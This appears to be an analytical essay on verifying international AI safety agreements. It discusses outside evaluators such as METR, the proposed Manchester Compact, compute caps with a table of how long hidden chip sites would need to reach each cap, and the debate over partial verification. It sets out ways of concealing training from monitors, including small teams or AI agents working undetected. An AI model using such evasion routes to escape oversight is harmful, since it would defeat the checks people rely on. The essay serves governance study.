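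Still, METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

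SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but friendship can also influence people. These objections matter most if the purpose is to reassure a suspicious rival, because officials in Beijing have little reason to accept the word of a respected nonprofit, even if an ordinary reader might.

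OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its statement "Our first phase of embedded assessments", each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR now has people working with both companies. In principle, it could tell each company whether the other was keeping to a shared limit, without revealing how either builds its models. Evaluators could also supply the "clear evidence" about competitors that Anthropic requires before it has a duty to delay. To do that, they would need every serious competitor, including developers in China, to let them in and allow them to report what they found.

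### What current proposals would need

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced it under the title "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI". The proposed compact has four parts, and they differ greatly in how easily anyone could check them:

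- **Independent checks** are the easiest to confirm. A government can show that evaluators exist, what access they have and whether they may publish.
- **Disclosure of risks and incidents** is harder, because a country that reports no incidents may have had none or may be hiding them. Checking would require internal logs, interviews or whistleblowers.
- **Human oversight** would require inspectors to see how people use AI in practice. Armed forces would be very reluctant to show them.
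- **Beneficial use** is too vague to check until negotiators define what it rules out.

Like the compact's disclosure rule, the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up gives each side a way to report an accident but no way to detect one that the other has concealed. American companies have made a pledge that is easier to check. According to Anthropic, those that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

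Other proposals would cap the computing used to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several, whose strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second.

| Chips at the hidden site | Could satellites find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
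| 1,000 | Probably not | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone disguises it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Probably, even if someone disguises it | 7 hours | 10 months |

A cap of 10²⁷ is much easier to verify, because breaking it within a year takes a site that would be hard to hide. But that cap would have allowed the training of Grok 4, which used about half that much computing. A cap of 10²⁴ would have ruled out even Kimi K2 Thinking, but a cheater could break it in a month at a site that satellites would probably miss. Better algorithms make verification harder over time, because developers need less computing to build a model of a given ability, so a cap has to keep falling to have the same effect.

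### Is partial verification enough?

Skeptics can point out that some of the most important research uses too little computing power to detect. Scher, who supports a halt to the development of superintelligence, cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. A state could keep every declared data center within the rules while a small team, or a group of AI agents, worked on the next breakthrough elsewhere. Critics of arms control add that governments heavily committed to an agreement are reluctant to accuse the other side of breaking it. The strongest technical methods for verifying compliance also do not exist yet, while AI changes within months.

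Optimists reply that a deal can work without perfect monitoring. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the required detection rate is always below 100%, because cheaters also have something to lose. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the side that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the leader stops sharing, the other side can start racing again, so the bargain can hold without perfect monitoring. But when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither very large nor very small.

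Scher notes that many ideas that work on a few chips fail at a larger scale, so a secret team would eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster to test them. Baker and colleagues argue that states could combine six largely independent kinds of verification: security features in chips, two kinds of monitoring device, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each independently detected 40% of violations, together they would detect about 95% (1 − 0.6⁶). Their independence is doubtful, since a government that can silence whistleblowers can also coach interviewees.

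The optimists have the better argument about large training runs, but the skeptics are more convincing about small-scale research. Verification could therefore reassure a planner who fears that a rival is secretly training an enormous model, but not a planner who fears that the rival will find a new approach that needs very few chips.

The most hopeful part of Vaynman and Volpe's argument is that people can change how easy a technology is to check and how much an inspection reveals. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for small computing clusters that both sides can secure and trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that verification is one of the safer research subjects for rivals to study together. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for checking nuclear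 limits in their Joint Verification Experiment, while they were still rivals. American and Chinese scientists could start testing such methods for AI before either government promises to slow down.
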